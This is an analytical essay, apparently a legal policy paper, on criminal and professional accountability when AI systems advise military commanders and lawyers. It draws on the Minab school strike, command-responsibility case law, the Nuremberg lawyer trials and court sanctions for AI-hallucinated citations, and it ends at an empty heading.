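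Users of Pentagon computers accept a notice that the government may monitor what they type and use it for any authorised purpose. The notice exempts privileged communications, including those with lawyers. A soldier who asks GenAI.mil a legal question should therefore assume that an investigator may read it.

The hearsay rule wouldn't keep the AI's answer out of court if the prosecutor offered it only to prove what the commander had read. Proving what appeared on the screen is harder. Repeating the question later proves little, because a model can answer differently the next day and may have been updated since. Investigators therefore need a log made at the time. If officers see the log mainly as evidence against them, some will stop asking the AI for advice, although under a rule like the German one a commander who never asked is worse off than one who did.

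### The Minab school

The strike on the primary school in Minab, on the first day of the Iran war, shows how these rules apply to real commanders. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, while other reports put the number of children killed at 120 or more.

According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), satellite images from 2013 show the school and a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard in a single compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems were not connected. A separate surveillance tool also detected the changes, but this had no effect either,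 and the targeting database still listed the site as a naval facility.

On these facts alone, Minab would resemble Belgrade. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argued in March that people who checked the target against old records, without comparing satellite photos from different years, had no obvious reason to question the target.

In July, however, CNN reported that the databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed those warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the network's sources said the motive was "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The sources are anonymous and may have their own reasons to blame senior officers, and the Pentagon has published nothing that would confirm or refute their account. If their account is accurate,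 the commanders ignored correct advice rather than being misled by another agency.

AI's role in the error has not been established. Klare notes that critics blamed overreliance on AI for errors and civilian deaths in the campaign, and the Maven system was proposing targets rapidly that day. But Semafor's sources blamed people, and Just Security observed in the summer that nobody had publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. A simple rule that checks a record's date could warn that the record is old, without any AI.

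Under the reasonable commander test, the commanders' best argument is urgency. On the first day of a war, an attacker wants to hit many targets before the enemy can move them, and the analysts needed to recheck every old record were already overstretched. This argument is fair for missile launchers but weaker for a building that had stood in the same place for more than a decade, in a war whose first day the United States helped choose. Comparing old and new satellite images would have revealed the wall, and information about the school was public. It is hard to see how the attackers did "everything feasible" to verify this target, and if they did not, the strike was unlawful.

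Iranian officials call the strike a war crime. The Jerusalem Post's *Senators demand Pentagon release Iran school strike investigation findings* reports the American reply that the United States never intentionally targets civilians. That reply would be enough against a charge under the Rome Statute's standard, because knowing that a record may be out of date falls far short of knowing that the building is a school. It would not be enough under the Galić standard, which requires only recklessness, or against an American charge of dereliction, which requires only neglect. Human Rights Watch (2026) asks for prosecutions "where appropriate", and in practice the lesser charges are the most likely.

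Much would depend on what the warnings looked like. If one appeared beside the Minab record and a named officer dismissed it, a prosecutor would have the beginnings of a case against that officer. If the platform showed the same alert on thousands of records and a commander switched it off for all of them, that decision would be weaker evidence of what anyone knew about Minab. Switching off the alert would arguably be the more serious failure, however, because it exposed every old site on the list to the same mistake.

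The investigation should be able to settle this. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and that investigators would interview everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike. They submitted their findings to US Central Command in April. In July the Associated Press (2026) noted that the administration had still not accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. An official told CNN that the delay arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. President Trump told Fox News in July that he didn't think "anybody is ever going to be able to say what happened there". In October, DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that senior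 officials meant to withhold the findings until after the November elections.

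## When a commander answers for the crimes of subordinates

In Variant D of the clinic case, soldiers fire on wounded fighters after the assistant tells them they may. The colonel gave no order, so direct liability hardly applies, and the charge to consider is command responsibility.

Courts and treaties define command responsibility in slightly different ways, but *War Torts*, a law journal article on autonomous weapons, lists the elements they share. A prosecutor has to prove that the superior had effective control over a subordinate, that the subordinate committed a crime or was about to, that the superior knew or had reason to know of it, and that the superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

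### Effective control

The leading case on control concerns Čelebići, a prison camp in Bosnia where guards murdered and tortured detainees in 1992. Zdravko Mucić ran the camp but had no letter appointing him, so he argued that he had not been its commander. In 2001 the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) considered his actual powers. He controlled the guards, arranged transfers and could release prisoners, and his own defence had said that discipline was far better when he was there.

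The judges defined effective control as the material ability to prevent crimes or punish the people who commit them. Rank creates a presumption of control, which the defence can rebut. The judges also endorsed the trial judges' warning that it would be unjust to hold people responsible for others' acts where the link of control is "absent or too remote".

### What the commander has to know

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines from October 1944 to September 1945, while his troops killed civilians and prisoners on a huge scale. An American military commission sentenced him to death. Oimann and Salatino (2025), researchers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, write that the prosecution had no evidence that he ordered the killings or knew of them. Yamashita said broken communications had kept him from controlling his troops. Two US Supreme Court justices dissented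 in his case.

The commission agreed that it would be "absurd" to treat a commander as a murderer because one soldier commits a murder. It held Yamashita liable because the crimes were widespread and he had made no effective attempt to discover and control them. Critics saw this as punishment without proof of fault. The Čelebići judges later read the case more narrowly, as holding that crimes on that scale, over so many months, must have put him on notice.

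Additional Protocol I put the rule into a treaty in 1977. Article 87 requires commanders to make sure their troops know the law, and to act when they are aware that people under their control have broken it or are going to. Article 86 holds superiors responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen, and did not do everything feasible to stop or punish it.

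In the Čelebići case, the prosecutors argued that commanders should also be liable if they lacked information about their subordinates' crimes because they had seriously neglected to obtain it. The judges disagreed, holding that a commander "had reason to know" only if some general information available to the commander pointed to possible crimes. The information can be vague, and the commander need not have read it. One example in the judgment is a report that soldiers had been drinking before a mission. But a commander who fails to set up a monitoring system may face only military discipline, unless the failure was a deliberate attempt to avoid finding out.

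Trial judges in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, had taken the wider view that ignorance through neglect was enough. The appeal judges rejected that view in 2004. IRMCT's *Had reason to know standard*, a digest from the court that took over the tribunal's remaining work, includes that ruling and others like it. Two of the other rulings matter for AI. In the case of Pavle Strugar, whose forces shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the judges held in 2008 that notice of a risk is enough, even if the risk is not strong. In the case of Milorad Krnojelac, a prison commander, they held in 2003 that the information must point to the right type of crime. Reports of beatings did not put him on notice of torture unless they also suggested that the guards had a purpose such as getting a confession.

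### The Rome Statute and the Bemba acquittal

Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets a broader standard for military commanders than the Čelebići judges did. It covers a commander who knew or "should have known" of the crimes, which suggests the duty to find out that those judges had rejected. Its standard for civilian superiors is narrower than both. Under the text in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, they must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them.

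Suppose that reports show an AI assistant telling troops they may commit a particular crime, and some of them then commit it. Whether their superior had the necessary knowledge would probably depend on where the reports were:

| Where the reports were | Yugoslavia tribunal | ICC, military commander | ICC, civilian superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The superior had read them | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they were clear enough |
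| They lay unread in the superior's inbox | Yes | Yes | Only if the superior chose to ignore them |
| Only the supplier had them | No, unless the superior avoided asking on purpose | Perhaps, if a careful commander would have asked | No |

The ICC's best-known case on Article 28 ended in an acquittal. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, sent his militia into the Central African Republic in 2002, where its members murdered, raped and looted. Trial judges convicted him in 2016, and the appeal judges reversed the conviction in 2018 by three votes to two.

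The acquittal rested on the scope of the charges and on the measures Bemba had taken, which included inquiries and a court-martial. It did not change the "should have known" rule. On appeal, the ICC (2018) held that commanders may weigh costs and benefits and choose the least disruptive measure, as long as they can reasonably expect it to work. Judges must avoid hindsight and identify what the commander should have done in practice. The majority also thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of a remote commander with troops in a foreign country.

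The two dissenters would have upheld the conviction and, as the ICC noted, believed the majority had applied the wrong standard of review. A contributor to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* complained that the majority had set the bar for commanders "quite low". The judgment is much more generous to commanders who do something than to those who do nothing.

### Why wrong advice usually falls outside the doctrine

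Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and giving wrong legal advice is rarely a crime. The major in Variant A was careless, but an honest mistake about a warning is not a war crime, so the colonel cannot be liable for failing to prevent one. A lawyer who knowingly clears an unlawful attack, however, may be committing a crime.

An AI system is even further from committing a crime, because it lacks the mental element a crime requires. Rethinking SLIC, a website on secondary liability for international crimes, points out that this might rule out command responsibility for the acts of autonomous weapons. A commander's duty to punish subordinates also makes no sense when applied to software.

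Looking only at the strike and ignoring the adviser does not help either. In Variants A and B, the people who approved and carried out the attack probably committed no crime that the ICC could try. If so, a general above them has no crime by a subordinate to answer for.

Variant C is different because the colonel orders troops to shoot the wounded. A general in command of the colonel could be liable for that, and the proof might come from the assistant. If the assistant logs every question and the log goes to the general's headquarters, the entry showing that the colonel overruled a correct answer would be information in the general's possession, even if nobody had read it. The general should have stopped the shooting if the entry arrived in time, and must have the colonel investigated if it arrived afterwards.

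### Variant D, element by element

In Variant D, the subordinates are the soldiers, so it doesn't matter that the assistant has no mental element.

**Control** is the easiest part to prove, because the colonel can give the soldiers orders, take the assistant away from them and have them disciplined. It would be harder to prove if the soldiers belonged to an allied contingent that took only some of its orders from the colonel.

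The soldiers committed a crime because their mistake was one of law, which is no excuse. If the assistant had instead wrongly identified people on a drone feed as armed and about to shoot, the soldiers' mistake would have been one of fact, and the colonel would have no war crime to answer for.

Knowledge will be the hardest element for the prosecutor to prove, because the colonel's reports were about software, while the law requires notice of what soldiers might do. The prosecutor's best argument is that the Čelebići judges counted the troops' level of training and instruction among the things that can put a commander on notice, and an assistant that tells soldiers they may shoot the wounded is giving them false instruction. After Strugar, the risk that someone will act on that instruction doesn't have to be high.

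The colonel's lawyer would rely on Krnojelac. Whether the earlier reports gave notice of this crime depends largely on what "similar errors" means in the description of Variant D. Reports that the assistant had told another unit that wounded fighters remain targets until they surrender would have given notice, but reports that it had failed to mention warnings before attacks on hospitals would not.

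The defence could add that every recruit learns not to shoot the wounded, so the colonel could expect soldiers to disregard a bad answer. The Rwanda tribunal gave some support to this kind of argument in 2002, when it distinguished information about a general situation from information that one's own subordinates might commit crimes. But the argument is weaker if the reports show that soldiers asked the assistant about wounded fighters, since people who are sure of a rule don't usually ask about it.

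**Measures.** The colonel received the reports and left the assistant in use. After Bemba, no court could insist that the colonel should have withdrawn it, because it might also have been translating documents and tracking supplies. But the colonel could easily have issued a one-line order that nobody was to fire on the wounded, regardless of the assistant's advice. That order would have been possible even if a higher headquarters required every unit to use the tool.

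The case would be harder to decide if the colonel had passed the reports to the supplier and waited for a repair that then failed. The Bemba judges considered a similar situation, in which a commander sets up inquiries and others carry them out badly. The commander is at fault only if the shortcomings were serious, the commander knew of them, and correcting them was possible and within the commander's authority.

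The colonel must also have the soldiers investigated after the shooting, even if no one had told the colonel about the assistant's errors before then and there was no chance to prevent it. But investigating doesn't excuse an earlier failure. A guide from the Case Matrix Network, which advises national courts on international crimes, quotes the Yugoslavia tribunal's rule that a superior who failed to prevent a crime can't make up for it by punishing the culprits later.

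The ICC also requires that the crime happened "as a result of" the commander's failure to exercise proper control, whereas the Yugoslavia tribunal did not require proof of causation. If the soldiers had already decided to kill and consulted the assistant only to have something to show afterwards, the colonel could argue that withdrawing the assistant would not have prevented the killings.

A court could convict the colonel on these facts if the reports concerned wounded fighters or something very close. An American colonel would more likely face a charge of dereliction of duty, because the US military code has no general provision on command responsibility.

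### Treating software as a subordinate

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want courts to extend the doctrine much further. Their main example is Lavender, the Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. It reportedly had an error rate of ten per cent, and analysts often spent only twenty seconds on a name, mainly checking that it belonged to a man. Scharf and Bazzy argue that if human review is a formality, the people who shaped the system's output should be held responsible.

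One proposal would have courts treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" and adapt a commander's traditional duties to them. The duty to train subordinates would become a duty to design and test the software, and the duty to prevent violations would become a duty to monitor it and be able to stop it. Discipline would fall on the people behind the software. Developers, procurement officers and operators would each count as a "de facto commander" of the part of the system they control.

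Scharf and Bazzy prefer this to strict liability, which would punish people without proof of fault and would, in their view, require a new treaty. They say their own approach needs only flexible judges. The approach is attractive because the people best placed to correct a bad model are often far from the battlefield.

The proposal is difficult to reconcile with the requirement of effective control, which Scharf and Bazzy mention only in a footnote. A developer can often change the software more easily than the colonel can, and in that sense has more power to prevent a bad answer. But a developer can't give the soldiers orders or punish them. A procurement officer may have no power over the tool once the contract is signed. The Čelebići judges accepted commanders without formal rank only if they had powers "substantially similar" to those of formal commanders, and most people in a software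 company would not qualify. Those who did would usually be civilians, so the ICC would judge them under its narrower rule for civilian superiors, whereas Scharf and Bazzy write as if "should have known" applied to everyone.

The lack of an underlying crime is a more serious obstacle. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI "lacks the capacity for agency or intent", so by their account the digital subordinate commits no crime. A court could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have committed one, but the answer would usually still be no. If Lavender marks a baker as a militant because he shares a phone with one, it has made a mistake that an honest analyst might make, and no commander is criminally liable for failing to prevent such a mistake. Treating software like a human subordinate therefore closes very little of the accountability gap. The comparison is weaker still for an AI legal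 adviser, which neither chooses the target nor fires.

Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating AI systems as "digital co-perpetrators", with the humans around them as accessories. They base this on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted in 2014 of contributing to crimes committed by a group. But the fighters who attacked the village in that case meant to kill people. If everyone involved in a strike acted in good faith, there is again no crime to be an accessory to.

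The law must also give fair warning, so that people can know in advance what could make them criminals. As the Čelebići judges said, judges may clarify existing law. But in the 2002 Rwanda case, the appeal judges called it "unfair" to convict someone under a form of responsibility that international law had not clearly defined. An engineer who tuned a language model in 2024 had no reason to think of herself as a military commander. The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* questions whether the traditional doctrine is fair even to real commanders, because it is unclear what they can foresee an AI system doing.

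Legislation would solve the problem of warning, at least for future cases, and it wouldn't have to be a treaty. In an older count, the Case Matrix Network found that at least 16 of the ICC's 123 member states had put all or many of the requirements for military commanders into national law, and at least 50 others had some provision for punishing commanders. A parliament could also create a specific offence, such as keeping a targeting or legal tool in service after learning of a dangerous fault, without having to classify the accused as a commander.

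### More commanders, or fewer?

Scharf and Bazzy want more people to count as commanders so that responsibility doesn't disappear among many contributors. Legally, this needn't reduce anyone's responsibility, because defendants don't divide criminal liability between them. A guilty colonel is still guilty if an engineer is convicted too.

In practice, treating everyone who worked on a tool as a commander could still weaken accountability. Suppose forty engineers, five testers and three procurement officers worked on the clinic assistant. If all 48 are commanders, each has a duty to act on a report that it gives dangerous answers, and each can assume that somebody else is doing so. At trial, each could say that another had a better chance to prevent the crime. The prosecutor would still have to prove what each one knew, and an engineer who worked only on the map display knew nothing about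 the wounded. There would probably be many possible defendants and few convictions. It would be more useful to decide beforehand who can switch the tool off and who receives the error reports, and to hold those people to those duties.

Cho (2026), in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, keeps the ordinary meaning of a superior but proposes a presumption that would shift the evidentiary burden to superiors who use AI decision support, because the software's opacity makes fault so hard to prove. This would concentrate responsibility on people who actually command. But the Rome Statute protects the accused from any reversal of the burden of proof, and the judges in *Bemba* held that the defendant did not have to show that his measures were sufficient. The ICC could hardly adopt such a presumption without an amendment, though a military disciplinary board might.

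### Who feels responsible

Oimann and Salatino discuss a psychology experiment in which Markus Kneer and Markus Christen asked people in Japan, Germany and the United States about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. The Japanese participants held the commander equally responsible whether the commander had sent the machine or a human pilot. The Germans and Americans held the commander more responsible for sending the machine. So ordinary people seem willing to blame commanders for what machines do.

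But they still blamed the commander who sent the machine less than they blamed a human pilot for the same act. Oimann and Salatino conclude that some "residual responsibility" does not fall on the commander. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the total blame should be as large as it would have been with a human pilot, which they acknowledge other philosophers dispute.

In a 2018 experiment, Emilie Caspar and colleagues had volunteers take turns as a commander, an agent who obeyed, and a victim who received painful shocks. To measure the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused a result, they asked participants how much time had passed between an act and its result. People judge the gap to be shorter when they have this feeling. Agents felt less agency when they followed orders, and commanders felt less when they gave orders than when they delivered the shock themselves. In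 a later study, commanders rated themselves more responsible when they gave orders to a robot than to a person.

None of this shows how a colonel feels about a legal assistant, and giving shocks in a laboratory is very different from commanding a brigade. Oimann and Salatino are careful not to draw legal conclusions from it. Commanders have always answered for crimes they didn't feel they had committed, and the objections to Yamashita's conviction were about his control and knowledge, not his feelings. Oimann and Salatino accept that command responsibility could extend to AI subordinates but advise caution, because superiors might learn to use the machine as a scapegoat. Treating it as a subordinate gives a colonel somebody to blame for its mistakes, which treating it as a tool does not.

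### The duties commanders already have

Some writers think commanders need no new doctrine. Matthew Miller, in *Command Responsibility* (2021), points out that commanders have never directly controlled each engagement, but have broad control of an operation and responsibility for their forces' compliance with the law. He would define "meaningful human control", a much-disputed phrase in talks on autonomous weapons, as the control a commander needs for responsible command. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) likewise calls for reasserting the existing responsibilities of command. It warns leaders against using machine output as "moral insulation", which makes violence feel technically authorised rather than like their own decision.

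The existing duties cover much of the colonel's situation in Variant D. Article 87 requires commanders to see that their troops know the law, and an assistant that misinforms them about it defeats that purpose. The trial judges thought Bemba could have, among other things, trained his troops properly, supervised them and issued clearer orders. The appeal judges objected to using such a list in the abstract, but didn't deny that training and supervision can be necessary. A colonel can train, supervise and give clearer orders to soldiers who use AI without treating the software as a soldier.

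*Duty of commanders*, in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, stresses that these duties also extend further than the criminal law. In Variant A, a colonel who let one major sign forty AI drafts in a shift could face discipline for poor supervision even if nobody committed an ICC crime. Whether such discipline is enough depends partly on whether armed forces impose it, and the secrecy over Minab is not encouraging. The duties don't cover the engineers, who have no troops to train.

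One advantage of discipline over command responsibility is that it can be imposed before anyone commits a crime. The colonel's superiors could have acted as soon as the colonel ignored the first report about the assistant, before any soldier had asked the assistant about the wounded.

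## When the legal adviser answers for the advice

A legal adviser can go to prison for advice that leads to a war crime, but this hardly ever happens when the advice was merely wrong. The few lawyers convicted knew what they were helping to do. A careless lawyer is more likely to face a reprimand, a poor evaluation or the loss of a law licence.

### The lawyers convicted at Nuremberg

In 1947 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried fourteen judges, prosecutors and senior officials of the German justice system. According to the ICRC's *In re Altstötter and Others (The Justice Trial)*, the prosecution accused them of making and enforcing criminal laws and of committing crimes by denying fair trials. The tribunal convicted ten. Lawyers often cite the Justice case, correctly, to show that their profession offers no immunity. But it is weak authority on legal advice, because the defendants ran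 courts and a ministry.

One of them, Franz Schlegelberger, had been acting minister of justice. Ciammaichella, in *A Legal Advisor's Responsibility to the International Community*, notes that the tribunal accepted in part his explanation that he had tried to keep the ministry in Hitler's favour so that Himmler's police would not take over its work, but convicted him anyway. A military lawyer who signs bad opinions in the hope of restraining a commander later could expect a similar defence to fail.

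Rudolf Lehmann's case is much closer to legal advice. He was the chief lawyer of the German armed forces' high command from 1938 until the surrender, and another American tribunal tried him in the High Command case (the judgment is in Legal Tools, an online library of war-crimes documents). In the spring of 1941 Lehmann drafted and negotiated an order that let troops in the Soviet Union punish civilian suspects without a trial. A general on the army staff wanted to leave doubtful cases to the military courts. Lehmann objected, and the final order gave the courts no jurisdiction. He had expected that the courts would acquit people for lack of evidence and that Hitler would then complain that they were too lenient. The judges concluded that he had been ready to sacrifice innocent lives to spare the courts that criticism.

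Lehmann also worked on the order to kill captured Allied commandos. He contributed none of its cruelty, but he suggested arguments to make it look legal, which the judges thought he "apparently did not believe himself". They held him responsible for this work too, and for his part in decrees against civilians in occupied countries. They cleared him of responsibility for the order to kill captured Soviet political officers, because he had made only an immaterial change to its wording. They sentenced him to seven years in prison.

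Lehmann turned criminal ideas into working orders and offered legal arguments he thought were false. *The German High Command Trial* (United Nations War Crimes Commission, 1949) reports that the tribunal's rule for staff officers covers anyone who drafts an order to carry out a criminal idea, whether personally or by having subordinates write it. A lawyer who knowingly had an AI assistant write such an order would hardly escape that rule just because software did the drafting.

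Lawyers who object are in a better position, though it is unclear how much they must do to oppose an order. Ciammaichella infers from the conviction of Curt Rothenberger, another justice official, that they must do everything possible, since the tribunal convicted him "notwithstanding his many protestations to the contrary". The phrase more likely refers to his denials in court than to protests he made at the time. The case of Wilhelm von Leeb, a field marshal tried in the High Command case, is a better guide. The judges cleared him over the order to kill political officers because he had opposed it in every way short of open refusal.

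### Aiding a crime by giving advice

A lawyer who drafts no orders can still be guilty of aiding and abetting. The Yugoslavia tribunal required practical help, encouragement or moral support that had a substantial effect on the crime. The helper also had to know that it would assist the crime, but did not have to want the crime to happen. (For a time the tribunal's judges disagreed about whether the help also had to be aimed specifically at the crime. They acquitted a Yugoslav army chief, Momčilo Perišić, on that ground in 2013 and rejected the requirement in another case less than a year later.)

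The Rome Statute is more demanding. Article 25(3)(c) covers a person who helps "for the purpose of facilitating the commission of such a crime", so knowledge alone is not enough. American military law similarly requires the helper to share the criminal purpose.

Suppose the colonel wants wounded fighters shot and asks the major to approve it first. The major knows this would be a crime but writes "no legal objection" because the colonel is about to write the major's evaluation. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's test, the major is guilty if the opinion had a substantial effect on the shooting. At the International Criminal Court, the major could argue that the purpose was to please the colonel, not to get anyone killed. The argument is poor, since the major pleased the colonel by making the killing easier, but a prosecutor would have to defeat it. The prosecutor could also use Article 25(3)(d),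 under which knowledge is enough if the major contributed to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose.

Neither test covers a lawyer who makes an honest mistake. Ciammaichella would use a sliding scale, on which a lawyer with great influence over a policy could be guilty for missing what a reasonable legal adviser would have seen. The argument starts from the High Command judges' statement that commanders are not criminally responsible for "a mere error in judgment as to disputable legal questions". Commanders in the field may assume that somebody has checked their orders, but Ciammaichella reasons that lawyers are the ones who do the checking and that they have the time and resources for it.

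The proposal is hard to reconcile with the same judgment, which required every defendant to have known that the act was criminal. The proposal also assumes that the lawyer has time to deliberate, as Lehmann did, but a major with eighteen minutes per target has little. Ciammaichella also suggests holding lawyers liable under command responsibility if their advice created a "permissive climate" for crimes. But most legal advisers cannot give the troops orders or punish them, so they lack the effective control that the doctrine requires.

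Aiding and abetting also requires an underlying crime. If a strike was unlawful but not a war crime, the lawyer who cleared it cannot be an accomplice to a war crime.

### The interrogation memos

In August 2002 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, advised on how far the CIA could go in interrogating suspected terrorists. John Yoo drafted much of the advice and Jay Bybee, the head of the office, signed it. In one memo the office argued that physical pain was torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death. In another it approved waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. The department later withdrew the memos.

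The department's ethics office investigated for about five years. In 2009 it found that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct and that Bybee had recklessly disregarded his duties. It wanted to refer both men to their state bars. David Margolis, a senior career official, overruled it in January 2010. He thought the ethics office had not judged the two against a clear, established standard, and that Yoo's views of presidential power were extreme but sincere. He found that both men had used poor judgment, which is not misconduct, and did not refer them. By then Yoo was a law professor and Bybee was a federal appeals judge.

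Attorney General Eric Holder had meanwhile announced that the department would not prosecute interrogators who had acted in good faith within the legal advice. The interrogators could therefore point to the advice, and the lawyers could point to their sincere belief in it. Responsibility had to be spread across only two groups for both to have a defense.

A lawyer's sincere belief in the advice is a fair defence to a criminal charge, because otherwise every lawyer who lost an argument would risk prosecution. It is a much weaker defence to a charge of incompetence. Margolis's decision shows that professional discipline can also fail, even when investigators have a written opinion, a named author and years to work.

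### Professional duties when a lawyer uses AI

American judge advocates answer to their service's rules of professional conduct and to the state that licensed them. In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states have adopted in some form, applied those rules to generative AI in *Formal Opinion 512*. The opinion is advisory and creates no new duties. *Legal Ethics & Artificial Intelligence in Our Dual Profession* (Cranston, 2026), a training outline for military lawyers, pairs it with a newer Army policy, memo 26-01, which requires human review.

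The first requirement is competence, which under the ABA opinion means that lawyers must reasonably understand an AI tool's benefits and risks or get help from somebody who does. The Army memo similarly requires them to understand the tool's capabilities and limitations. For the major, this would include knowing that models usually go wrong by failing to identify that a rule applies. A lawyer who knew that would check a draft for omissions as well as reviewing what it said.

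The duty of competence may eventually require legal advisers to use AI tools. In *Large Language Models*, written for the Air Force's JAG Corps, DeLaCerda says that avoiding the tools altogether is perhaps the most prudent course in many cases, but warns that lawyers will have to ask whether *not* using them violates that duty. If an assistant reliably caught missing warnings that tired lawyers overlooked, a major who left it switched off would have to explain why.

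Confidentiality is more complicated for military lawyers than for lawyers in a firm. DeLaCerda describes two tests for an AI tool. The armed forces must have approved it for the government information involved, and it must keep the client's information from people who shouldn't see it. An approved system can fail the second test if, for example, it lets military prosecutors and defence lawyers, who belong to the same corps, read each other's prompts. Removing sensitive details before typing is a poor solution because it makes the answer less useful and tempts the lawyer to put the details back. The article predates GenAI.mil, but moving everyone onto one platform does not remove the problem. If the colonel's staff could read the major's prompts, they would learn of the major's doubts before the major had decided what to advise.

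DeLaCerda also reports Navy guidance from 2023 that recommends against using commercial language models for any operational purpose, even with unclassified information.

The duty to supervise applies even to lawyers who never use the tool themselves. The ABA opinion requires managing lawyers to set policies for its use and see that people follow them. The Army memo also makes supervisors responsible. A senior lawyer who gives one major 40 AI-drafted assessments in a shift, knowing that the major can't review them properly, may have breached a duty too. The duty to supervise is one of the few rules that apply directly to the person who set the workload.

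Finally, lawyers owe their clients independent judgment and candid advice. In the ABA's view, a lawyer may start from an AI draft but may not leave professional judgment to the tool. A major who signs the draft without forming a view of their own has breached this duty, even if the draft is correct. But nobody is likely to discover the breach unless the strike goes wrong for some other reason.

### What courts have done about unchecked AI output

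Civilian courts have often dealt with lawyers who did not check AI output. Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches in Paris, keeps a database of rulings in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material an AI invented. By 10 October 2026 it listed 1,492 American decisions. The *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), from Vaquill AI, a company that writes for lawyers who use AI, counts the American decisions that involve lawyers rather than people representing themselves. There were 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

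Most of these rulings impose no fine. Langham (2026) used the same database in July and counted 1,192 American instances since the start of 2025. About one in eight led to a fine or other payment, and about one in fifteen to a disciplinary referral. The rates for lawyers must be higher, since more than half the American entries involve people without a lawyer, whom a bar association can't discipline.

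Vaquill AI examined 19 American matters order by order and found that the amounts ordered ranged from $2,000 to $110,204, with most of the larger sum going towards the other side's legal fees. Some lawyers also lost the right to appear in a court for six months or two years. In the latest case, from 24 November, Ohio's highest court suspended a lawyer indefinitely. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that four invented cases were only part of the reason. She had also neglected clients and failed to pay what courts had ordered.

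The cases most like the major's involve lawyers who signed filings they had not read. In a suit against Walmart in Wyoming, a lawyer used his firm's AI platform to draft motions that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. The judge removed him from the case and fined him $3,000. Two colleagues who had signed the motions without reviewing them paid $1,000 each. In Mississippi in June 2026, two local lawyers who had neither drafted nor reviewed their side's filings also paid $1,000 each, and the judge disqualified them from the case.

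Lack of time has helped at least one lawyer avoid a fine. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers in breach but did not fine the local one, who had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors.

Courts have treated lying about a mistake more harshly than the mistake itself. In April 2026 a federal judge in North Carolina publicly reprimanded a government lawyer who had filed a brief with invented quotations in a case against the Defense Department. The judge did not believe the lawyer's account of how the brief came to be filed. The court imposed no fine because of the professional consequences he had already suffered, which suggests that those consequences were the main penalty.

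AI tools can also invent facts. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports a case in which ChatGPT made up police testimony. The client can suffer as well. Training slides from CAAF, the highest American military court, include a New York case from February 2026 in which a judge entered judgment against a client because his lawyer kept citing invented cases.

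All these errors came to light in a setting designed to expose them. A brief goes to an opponent who wants to find mistakes and to a judge who can look up every citation. Opponents now also have a financial reason to look, because courts may order payment for their time. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations.

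A legal assessment of a strike has no opposing reader looking for errors. It is normally classified, the people in the targeted building never see it, and the commander who receives it often hopes it will approve the strike. According to Cranston, Army lawyers must report serious misconduct by colleagues, but a colleague would first have to check the draft against the law. A military lawyer's errors are therefore less likely to be discovered than those of a lawyer who files a brief in a contract dispute.

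### Three ways to get the same advice

The clinic's legal assessment could come from the major alone, from an assistant whose draft the major signs, or from an assistant that answers the colonel directly. If the major is American and the advice turns out to be wrong, the possible sanctions on the adviser differ like this:

| Sanction | The major drafts | The major signs an AI draft | No lawyer is involved |
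|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction for aiding a war crime | Possible if the major knew of the crime | Possible, but knowledge is harder to prove | None for the software |
| Charge of dereliction of duty | Possible for careless work | Possible for careless review | None for the software |
| Professional discipline | Possible | Possible, also for the supervising lawyer | None, unless a lawyer was responsible for the tool |
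| Poor evaluation or lost promotion | Likely if the error comes to light | Likely if the error comes to light | None; the armed force can withdraw the tool |

A major who signs an AI draft keeps nearly all of the formal accountability for it, but intent becomes harder to prove, mainly because there is less evidence. Prosecutors could show what Lehmann intended because his drafts and comments were in the files. If software wrote the assessment, its wording proves little about what the major thought, and "I didn't notice" becomes easier to believe. The major's prompts could restore some of that evidence. If the major typed "find a legal basis for this strike" and rejected three cautious drafts before accepting a fourth, that record would show intent more clearly than the records most lawyers leave.

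More accountability is lost when a lawyer no longer gives the advice. All four sanctions were meant for the lawyer, and they don't transfer to the colonel, who has no law licence and owes nobody a professional legal opinion. The colonel still answers for the strike, and a lawyer who tested or approved the tool may answer for that work, but nobody answers for the particular piece of advice.

### The pressure to say yes

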